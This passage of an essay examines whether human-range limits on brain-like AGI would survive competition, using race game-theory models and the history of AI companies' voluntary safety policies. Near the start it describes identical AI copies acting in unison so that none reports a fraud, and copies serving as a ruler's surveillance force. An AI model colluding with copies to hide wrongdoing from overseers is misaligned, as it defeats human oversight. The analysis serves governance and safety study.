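An owner can educate one machine and spread the cost across 1,000 copies. After that, the owner pays only for hardware, which is about one gaming graphics card per copy if Byrnes's estimate is right.

Copying can also make each worker more productive. Shulman suggests saving a mind when it is rested and alert, starting a copy from that state for each short task, and deleting the copy afterwards. He thinks this might multiply output severalfold on tasks that take less than about an hour.

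If 1,000 copies each think at 100 times human speed, they do 1,000 × 100 = 100,000 person-years of thinking in a calendar year. Each copy might be within the human range for every drive and for brain size, but together they would do as much thinking as a city of 100,000 people, without the city's variety.

That matters when the owner relies on many minds to correct one another's mistakes. Suppose the owner averages n estimates of the same quantity, and the errors of any two copies have a correlation ρ. The average is then only as accurate as this number of independent estimates:

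n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

If the correlation between copies' errors (ρ) is 0.5, 1,000 copies are about as good as two independent people, and if it is 0.1, about as good as ten. Adding more copies barely helps, because the equivalent number of independent people can never exceed 1/ρ. Different experiences would make the copies' errors less alike, but nobody can measure the correlation yet because the machines don't exist.

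*Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) offers some evidence about variety in today's language models. In a game where competing AI companies choose between safe and unsafe development, people's choices varied more than the models' did, and leading models followed more extreme strategies. An owner could reduce the correlation between machines' choices by raising several different machines, each with its own upbringing. But if one of them earned more than the rest, competition would favour copying it.

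Copies would also find it easier to act together. Suppose 100 people consider a fraud, and each independently has a 10% chance of reporting it. The chance that nobody does is 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about one in 38,000. If 100 identical copies were in identical circumstances, they would all make the same choice, and the chance that none reported the fraud would be 90%. The record of failed human conspiracies would therefore be a misleading guide to copies, even if each copy were as honest as a typical person. Identical twins are the closest human comparison, but they don't come in large groups, and Hanson expects copies of the same person to trust one another more than twins do.

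Shulman considers this unity both useful and dangerous. Testers could examine one saved mind exhaustively and apply the results to every fresh copy, and owners could delete copies before their values drifted. Copying therefore makes each worker more predictable, provided the tests covered the situations it meets. But Shulman notes that a ruler could staff an army, a bureaucracy and a police force with copies that shared one ideology, and even assign one to watch each resident. He uses the term "superorganism" for a group whose members willingly sacrifice themselves for shared aims. In *Shulman On Superorgs*, on Overcoming Bias, Hanson reads the paper as another argument for expecting a single mind to rule the world.

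Byrnes also suggests that copies could merge what they have learned. If the 1,000 fast copies did so at the end of the year, each might have up to 100,000 years of experience, and no evidence from humans shows how that would affect anyone's values. In *New version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety”*, he argues that a group of AGIs that exchange ideas is itself an AGI, just one that needs more chips. A developer could therefore get around a limit on the size of each machine by connecting many machines.

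### How competition could erode the limits

Byrnes expects these limits, like other precautions, to erode gradually. If many groups have AGIs, competition would encourage them to loosen control over their machines little by little, and to replace generous machines that have human social instincts with more selfish and competitive ones. A developer might raise the speed limit from 1 to 1.2 times human speed, find no problems, and raise it by another 20%. After 26 such steps, none of which looked drastic, the machine would be running at more than 100 times human speed.

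He argues more generally that trade-offs between safety and capability are unavoidable. Testing takes time and computing power that a developer could use to build a better AGI. Waiting for people to approve a plan slows the AGI down, and denying it money or internet access prevents it from doing some useful things. A developer who pauses an AGI to examine what it has recently learned may lose customers to a less careful company that keeps its AGI running.

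But Byrnes thinks a safety measure can be useful despite a trade-off. He asks how much the measure sacrifices, which AI safety researchers call the "alignment tax", and whether the safe machine can still do important work such as AI safety research. A working human-level machine should be able to do that research, since people already do it. The alignment tax is the bigger problem. Limiting a machine to one person's capacity might sacrifice little when machines are barely human-level, but the sacrifice would grow as competitors learned to build larger and faster ones.

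The trade-off is more severe for some limits than for others. A developer free of the limits can still choose a design that meets them, so in principle removing them can't make the best available design worse. In practice, developers may fail to find the best design, as when AlphaStar became weaker after DeepMind removed its limit on actions. Removing spite from a machine might also cost nothing commercially, but forbidding an owner to run a second copy of a profitable machine clearly costs money.

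Shulman describes a more dangerous version of the same pressure, in which experimenters could alter thousands of copies of an emulation to imitate the effects of drugs, surgery or genetic changes, and delete those that became ill or impaired. If a few changes raised productivity but also increased the risk of insanity or altered values, competition might force everyone to adopt them. A country that banned such changes could fall behind one that allowed them. Shulman also cites Bostrom's warning that unrestrained competition among emulations might eliminate happiness, conscious experience and humour. This process could start with a fully human mind if each change were chosen because it improved the work.

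### Two developers and a shared risk

A simple model shows when a developer would leave the human range. Suppose two developers, A and B, share a market worth 100. If both stay within the range or both leave it, each receives 50. If only one leaves, its machines do more work and it receives 70, while the other receives 30. Each developer that leaves also adds a 10% chance of a catastrophe that destroys both companies.

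| Expected income (A, B) | B keeps to the limits | B leaves |
|---|---|---|
| A keeps to the limits | 50, 50 | 27, 63 |
| A leaves | 63, 27 | 40.5, 40.5 |

A does better by leaving the limits whatever B does. If B keeps to them, A can expect 63 by leaving and 50 by staying. If B leaves, A can expect 40.5 by leaving and 27 by staying. B faces the same choice, so both leave, and each can expect 40.5 instead of the 50 it would have received had both kept to the limits. The chance of catastrophe is now 19%.

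With a market shift of a and a risk of q from each departure, A leaves while B keeps to the limits if:

(1 − q)(50 + a) > 50, or q < a / (50 + a)

If B has already left, A leaves too if:

(1 − q)² × 50 > (1 − q)(50 − a), or q < a / 50

When a is 20, these thresholds are about 29% and 40%. Both developers leave if the risk is below 29% and stay if it is above 40%. In between, each does what it expects the other to do. The thresholds are so high because the developers count only their own lost income and ignore everyone else's losses.

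The risk a developer will accept depends heavily on how much of the market shifts to the one that leaves the limits. If leaving shifts only 2 units of income, both developers stay within the limits once the risk exceeds 4%. If the one that leaves captures the whole market, it would accept a risk of up to 50%. The other would then always follow, since staying would earn it nothing.

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) find three similar regions in a more realistic model. Two firms continually choose how fast to develop their AI while safety research advances at a steady rate. When the leading firm's AI gets ahead of safety research, both firms face a risk of disaster. If the danger is low, racing is stable but lasting restraint is not. At intermediate levels both are stable, and at high levels only restraint is. Faster progress on safety and more patient firms make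 restraint easier.

A shared risk does not always restrain anyone. Suppose that B has already left the limits and that a second departure would add no danger. A then compares (1 − q) × 50 from leaving with (1 − q) × (50 − a) from staying. Both payoffs are multiplied by 1 − q, so A leaves however likely the catastrophe is. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion about the race to AGI, in which a catastrophe shared by all the players cancels out of their decisions. This result depends on A's choice having no effect on the danger. If every additional machine adds some risk, A still has a reason to hold back.

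*Against racing to AGI* (2025) disputes the assumption that racing is worthwhile. It argues that people may overestimate the benefits and that racing makes opponents more likely to race. In the two-developer model, these claims would mean a smaller market shift or a higher risk. Developers who accepted the argument would keep to the limits out of self-interest, but those who expected to win everything might not.

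Another game shows how a temptation can arise before the danger is visible. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), a player always earns more from a round by choosing unsafe development. Two players can expect 59 points each if they always choose safety, or 68 multiplied by the chance of avoiding a setback at the end if they never do. Safety is therefore better for both if the chance of a setback exceeds about 13%, but players can't see this from a single round. The title suggests that falling behind leads players to choose unsafe development, so a developer that had fallen behind might be the first to leave the human range.

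### What could make the limits hold

Diminishing returns would weaken the incentive to exceed human ranges. The research project that mostly waited for experiments gained almost nothing from running faster than 100 times human speed. Gan (2026) assumes in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* that quadrupling the computing for AI research only doubles the pace of progress at a given level of ability. But copies can move to new jobs when the old ones stop paying, so the owner of a useful AI worker would usually want more copies until wages fell to the cost of hardware.

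Some customers would pay for predictability. A hospital might prefer a machine that made mistakes at a human pace, because staff would know how to catch them. Hanson expects employers to want ems whose productivity varies little. However, a customer who wants reliability may prefer a machine that has been copied many times and has a long record of good work, even if it thinks 100 times faster than any person. Keeping settings within human ranges would be worth paying for only if it made machines more reliable than that record shows.

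Liability could keep developers within the limits by making it expensive to leave them. In the model with a 10% risk, a developer that leaves the limits gains 13 units if the other stays within them and 13.5 if the other leaves too. A penalty of 14 would keep both within the limits if it were certain to be imposed. If inspectors caught only one departure in ten, the penalty would have to be 140, which is more than the whole market is worth. Ordinary lawsuits would help with smaller harms, but Byrnes points out that nobody would be left to sue after the worst catastrophes, and that insurers would struggle to price a risk with no precedent.

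Coordination might work better, because each developer would lose less by holding back if the others did the same. In Gan's model, three competing AI companies pass through a dangerous period of development in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. A common rule on how much computing power they use for research lengthens the period to 69 months and cuts the chance to about 4%. The model is about the pace of research, not about keeping design settings within human ranges, and Gan takes the 75% risk from another group's scenario instead of estimating it. The model is more useful for showing that restraint by one company achieves much less than a common rule, because its competitors only partly slow down.

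Developers could also punish a company that leaves the limits by leaving them too. In the two-developer model, a company that leaves secretly for one year gains 13 units of expected income. If the other then leaves for good, the first loses 9.5 units in each later year, which wipes out the gain within two years. If the first company can hide for five years, it gains 65 units, and wiping out that gain takes nearly seven years. This simplified calculation ignores the chance that a catastrophe ends the competition early. Fudenberg and Koh similarly find that restraint is harder to sustain when companies can hide their progress.

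More information can make a race more dangerous. *Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) studies teams that each choose once how much safety to sacrifice in order to finish first. According to its abstract, the danger can grow with the number of teams, the hostility between them, and how much they know about one another. A team that knows it is just behind may take a desperate risk. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, companies can respond later to what they see, so information also makes punishment possible. Developers would need to know whether others were keeping to the limits, but not necessarily how close they were to winning.

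Another remedy is for every company to publish its research findings immediately. In Gan's model, none could then get ahead, and all would slow to the pace set by the common rule. Gan acknowledges that real companies publish late and keep some work private. Byrnes doubts that openness would help with brain-like AGI. He thinks it would speed up the final stage of development, and that nobody could enforce a ban on secret work if a small group with a few chips could build such an AGI.

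### Who is building brain-inspired AI

Work on brain-like AGI isn't led by a few companies, as work on language models is. In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025, updated July 2026), Byrnes describes scattered researchers who test ideas on toy models and publish their papers and code. He also includes neuroscientists such as Blake Richards, whose group studies how the cortex learns. These neuroscientists may not be trying to build brain-like AGI, but Byrnes thinks anyone who understood the brain's learning methods well enough would have little trouble building it.

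Byrnes names no developer that keeps its models within human limits on size or speed. Such a limit would have no practical effect yet, because current simulations of the cortex can do very little. He says that nearly all the researchers he can think of who are trying to replace language models with something more powerful already describe their work in safe-sounding terms such as "controllability" and "robustness". Researchers could easily use "human-like" in the same way, without limiting their models at all.

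The largest AI companies have not agreed to slow down either. Six AI and chip companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence in September 2026. According to Gan, the accord requires safety controls and audits but does not address how fast the companies develop AI.

Even a firm agreement among those companies might not cover the builders who mattered. Byrnes expects that once the method is known, tens of thousands of groups and individuals around the world will be able to train a superintelligent machine from scratch. If there were 10,000 of them, and each independently had a one in 1,000 chance of ignoring the limits, the chance that all of them complied would be 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about one in 22,000.

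## What became of AI companies' voluntary limits

No developer has promised to keep a machine's settings within human ranges. The nearest precedents are promises AI companies have made since 2023 to apply certain safeguards, or halt, if their models become able to do something dangerous. Anthropic and OpenAI both adopted such policies in 2023 and have since loosened parts of them, citing competitors as one reason.

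### Anthropic's promise to pause

The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, defined a series of AI Safety Levels. Each level was a set of safeguards against misuse of a model and theft of its weights, and more capable models needed higher levels. PC Gamer quotes the original policy as saying that this system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if safety work fell behind. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy potentially catastrophic models without adequate safeguards.

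On the policy's web page, Anthropic (2026) lists where it fell short in the first year. It finished one round of tests three days late, and some tests left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's full abilities. In one area, the tests were not designed to establish the safety margin the policy called for. Anthropic judged that these lapses posed minimal risk. The next version of the policy lengthened the interval between tests from three months to six and replaced the fixed margin with informal estimates. Anthropic argued that rushing made the tests worse, which is reasonable, but both changes brought the policy closer to what the company was already doing.

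The policy also led Anthropic to activate its third safety level in May 2025, mainly to stop people with modest resources from using its models to make chemical or biological weapons. The company built programs that screen users' requests and the model's answers, and it later described the cost as reasonable. Also in May 2025, it narrowed the level's security requirements, which no longer included protecting the model's weights from sophisticated insiders. Anthropic reasoned that the weapons risk came mostly from large numbers of outside users and that few employees would be able to steal a model.

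In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) and dropped the promise to pause. That promise concerned future models, and Anthropic withdrew it before keeping it required a pause. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI policy research group GovAI, notes that the company did not lower any safeguard already in place.

### The reasons for dropping it

In the post announcing the rewrite, Anthropic (2026) says it found its thresholds far more ambiguous than expected. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the tests didn't show that the risk was high. More powerful models were available before laboratory trials finished. Governments had also moved slowly, and one company might be unable to provide the highest safeguards alone. The think tank RAND had described security against the most capable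 attackers as "currently not possible".

Anthropic could have defined the higher levels to be easy to meet, but it thought this would undermine the spirit of the policy. A developer that had promised a human-sized memory could similarly make its promise easy to keep by choosing a convenient conversion between weights and synapses.

According to Firstpost, Anthropic also told Business Insider that the decision reflected "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation. Semafor quotes an executive who saw no sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". The 2025 version already allowed Anthropic to lower its required safeguards if a competitor was passing a threshold without equivalent ones.

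Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.4, in effect since July, argues that if one developer paused while others continued with weak safeguards, the most careless would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic adds that "this situation has not yet arisen" but looks likely enough to prepare for.

The policy now separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of others from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic says of the recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". In an appendix, it makes some promises that depend on competitors. These mostly concern "highly capable" models, which pass a threshold for automating AI research.

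| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It has a clear lead in building such a model | To delay as needed until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, for as long as the lead lasts |
| All competitors at that level have strong safeguards | To match or exceed them, and delay until it can |
| One competitor has a better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost | A significant effort to match it, but not necessarily a delay |
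| Competitors are close, and some have weak safeguards | No specific promise, though it would "strongly consider pausing" |

The last row has no entry of its own in the appendix but follows from what the other entries leave out. It is the situation in which competition is most likely to erode a limit. In the earlier model of two developers, each did whatever it expected the other to do when risk was in a middle range. Anthropic's conditional promises would help there if each company could see what the other was doing. Anthropic acknowledges that it will often lack the information to tell which situation it is in.

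### What became stricter

Anthropic promised to disclose more while the promise to stop disappeared. It now has to publish a report on the risks of its models every three to six months and show the full version to at least 200 employees. In some circumstances it must also give the report to outside reviewers who have no financial interest in the company. Staff can report violations anonymously.

Anthropic also publishes safety goals, which it says are not hard commitments, and grades its own progress. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reports that the company met one goal in October 2026, almost three months early. The goal was to have an internal method for bypassing its safeguards that worked at least as well as the combined efforts of the outsiders it pays to try.

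### Applying a numerical threshold

Anthropic has had trouble applying its threshold for automated research, even though the threshold includes a number. One way to meet it is for AI progress to run at twice its usual pace, plausibly because of automation. In the policy's example, computing and better algorithms normally multiply a model's effective scale by 9 each year, so making two years of progress in one would multiply it by 9 × 9 = 81.

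Anthropic revised this definition in April 2026 and again in July. *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, finds it plausible that the models of 15 July had already crossed the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from Anthropic's private figures. But most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking that the models had not crossed the threshold.

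On 10 November Anthropic said in a stock market filing that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models. Its plan for this stage includes fuller records of its AI development, ambitious security research and outside review of its risk reports. The plan includes a pause only if one of the competitor conditions applies.

A human-range limit would be harder to apply than this one. Anthropic and METR roughly agreed on what they were measuring, but argued over whether it had reached 2. Human learning rates vary so much from game to game that a company and its auditor could disagree about both the limit and whether a machine was within it.

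### OpenAI's framework

In December 2023, OpenAI published a first, "beta" version of its Preparedness Framework, which it called a living document for tracking and protecting against catastrophic risks (OpenAI, 2023). Under the framework, the company said it would not release any model that presented more than a "medium risk" (Fortune, 2025).

Under the second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company can now release a highly capable model if its safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk of severe harm. *OpenAI may ‘adjust’ its safeguards if rivals release ‘high-risk’ AI* (2025) reported a new clause that lets OpenAI adjust its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without similar protections. In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI says it would first confirm that the risks had really changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, and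 check that it did not meaningfully add to the overall risk. These conditions make it harder for OpenAI to weaken its requirements without announcing it, but OpenAI decides whether it has met them.

OpenAI also removed persuasion from the dangers the framework covers, because it did not fit the new definition of severe harm. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, found this reason unconvincing. He pointed out that the first version had set a critical threshold for content that could persuade almost anyone to act against their own beliefs or interests.

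Other parts improved. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an outside review, welcomes the new version's coverage of misaligned models used inside the company, which the first version barely mentioned. But it concludes that the framework is not much of a commitment, because the sections on safeguards don't specify how sure OpenAI must be that the safeguards work. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) said the framework remained the foundation of its approach, and published a separate document explaining how its practices fit new legal requirements in California and the European Union.

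### Limits that held at a cost

In April 2026 Anthropic released a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, only to selected organisations, citing a leap in its hacking ability. The organisations used it to secure their software in a programme called Project Glasswing. *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), a review of the public evidence by the research group Epoch AI, found that the model's ability to exploit software flaws was about seven months ahead of the trend, but that its practical advantage in finding them was unclear.

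The restriction on general use of such models lasted about two months. On 9 June, Anthropic released a model of the same class to the public, with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model (*Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, 2026). The US government later had Fable 5 pulled, according to Jeroen Vonk's blog post *Anthropic wants to slow AI down* (2026). By September Anthropic was offering it to business customers. The restriction was easier to bear than a human-range limit would be, because Anthropic could end it by building a safeguard. A company under a human-range limit would have no comparable way to end it until someone works out the theory of drives and experience that Byrnes says is missing.

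Customers can also pressure companies to relax safeguards. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* (2026) explains that some misuse is hard to detect without monitoring traffic, but many businesses don't want Anthropic to keep their data. Anthropic designed a system that stores the data under the customer's control. Until it was ready, the company let eligible customers use Fable 5 and its successor without data retention.

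In November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a greater sacrifice. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that the company had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. Amodei called this very substantial because the leading American companies are "rarely more than a few months apart". A six-week delay would use up nearly half of a three-month lead. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, adds that Anthropic had moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work and was moving more than 100 others.

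The delay is evidence that a company can hold back under competition, but its cost to the company is uncertain. Anthropic's shares rose about 7% after the announcement, so investors did not seem to expect much damage. The company was also slowing from a fast pace. Earlier that month, ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) had reported that Anthropic was developing AI twice as quickly as the year before.

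Amodei also wants a law that would make companies wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much more powerful model to develop the next one. So far, Anthropic is trying a 14-day wait on its own, which is about a sixth to a quarter of the wait it would accept if every company had to do the same.

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, argues that good practices spread through a "Race to the Top". He asks people who join Anthropic because of a particular safety practice to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies then take more interest in the practice. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar policies within months of Anthropic's first one. The same process could spread a human-range limit if enough researchers cared about it. But Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that a company that sets an example while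 racing towards superintelligence also encourages others to race.

### The White House Accord

Six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for all AI. Reuters reports in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that they agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. The law firm Arnold & Porter describes the commitments as voluntary.

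None of these steps limits a model's learning rate, size or reward function. Internal controls are the procedures a company uses to make sure its staff follow its rules. The standards could in principle require a company to record each important setting, have a second person approve any change, and let the auditor compare the record with the code. That would make a limit on settings easier to enforce, but someone would still have to decide on the limit, and an audit of the code would miss any learning that happens in the machine's activity.

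Secrecy would also be an obstacle. In its 2024 security plans, Anthropic listed hyperparameters among the sensitive assets it would keep even from many of its own employees. Its current policy forbids outside reviewers from disclosing confidential details such as a model's architecture or size. An auditor might therefore confirm that a machine was within its limits but be unable to publish the values.

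METR's evaluators had extensive access to private data for *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), and they could freely publish their main conclusions about risk. But Anthropic removed most of the evidence they had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. Competitors who wanted proof that a company was keeping to human settings would similarly have to trust the auditor.

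### A restraint that has largely held

Biologists have kept much more consistently to a limit on heritable genome editing, which changes the DNA of an embryo, egg or sperm so that the change can pass to later generations. At an international summit in 2015, scientists declared it irresponsible to create children this way until it was safe and society broadly agreed. The known exception is He Jiankui, a Chinese scientist who announced in 2018 that he had edited the embryos of twin girls. A third child was born later. Other scientists condemned him, his university dismissed him, and a Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison.

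The law supports this restraint in most places. In 2020, Baylis and colleagues surveyed the policies of 106 countries and found that 75 prohibited using edited embryos to start a pregnancy, five of them with exceptions, and that none explicitly permitted it. Professional rules also help, because a scientist needs a fertility clinic, willing parents and doctors, who can lose their licences. A programmer can train a machine without a licence, and possibly without anyone's help.

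Violations are also easier to establish in gene editing. A laboratory can check for a suspected edit by comparing a child's DNA with the parents', and the evidence remains for life. A scientist who wants credit for the edit has to tell people about it. The owner of a machine with an inflated learning rate can profit from it without telling anyone, and can change the rate before an inspector arrives.

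The largest difference between the ban on heritable editing and a human-range limit on AI is probably profit. Few people need heritable editing, because couples at risk of passing on a genetic disease can usually avoid it by screening embryos. The ban also leaves most of the gene-editing market open, since companies can still sell therapies that change only the patient's own body, including one for sickle cell disease. A human-range limit that covered speed and copies would instead forbid what makes a machine worth more than an employee. A developer with faster machines might also put its competitors out of business, which a clinic that edits embryos would not do.

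Even the restraint on genome editing may weaken as investors fund the work. In 2025 the start-up Preventive announced it had raised about $30 million to study whether embryo editing could be made safe. The restraint also did not stop He Jiankui, who was punished only after the twins were born. The birth of three edited children is a serious matter for them and their families, but society could absorb that failure. Society might not survive if someone equally determined had a superhuman machine.

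### How far the comparison reaches human ranges

The companies have mostly kept limits whose disadvantages they could predict and that they had some way of ending. They withdrew or qualified promises that could have stopped them for an unknown time while competitors continued. A cap on speed or the number of copies is more like the promises they withdrew or qualified. A limit on the strength of a drive might put the AGI's owner at no disadvantage, so the companies' retreat from burdensome promises is weak evidence about whether they would keep such a limit.

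A human-range limit would also apply from the start of a machine's development. Anthropic and OpenAI had to promise safeguards that nobody had invented against abilities that no model yet had. A developer of brain-like AGI could build a human-range limit into the first toy version, when it would give up almost nothing by doing so, and customers and regulators might come to expect the limit. That advantage would last only until someone found that a machine outside the limit performed better.

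Anthropic and OpenAI are large, closely watched companies whose staff can resign in protest and whose customers follow the news. Their conduct over three years may suggest how a similar company would act if it built a brain-like AGI, but it is a poor guide to the small groups that Byrnes expects, which might have no published policy.
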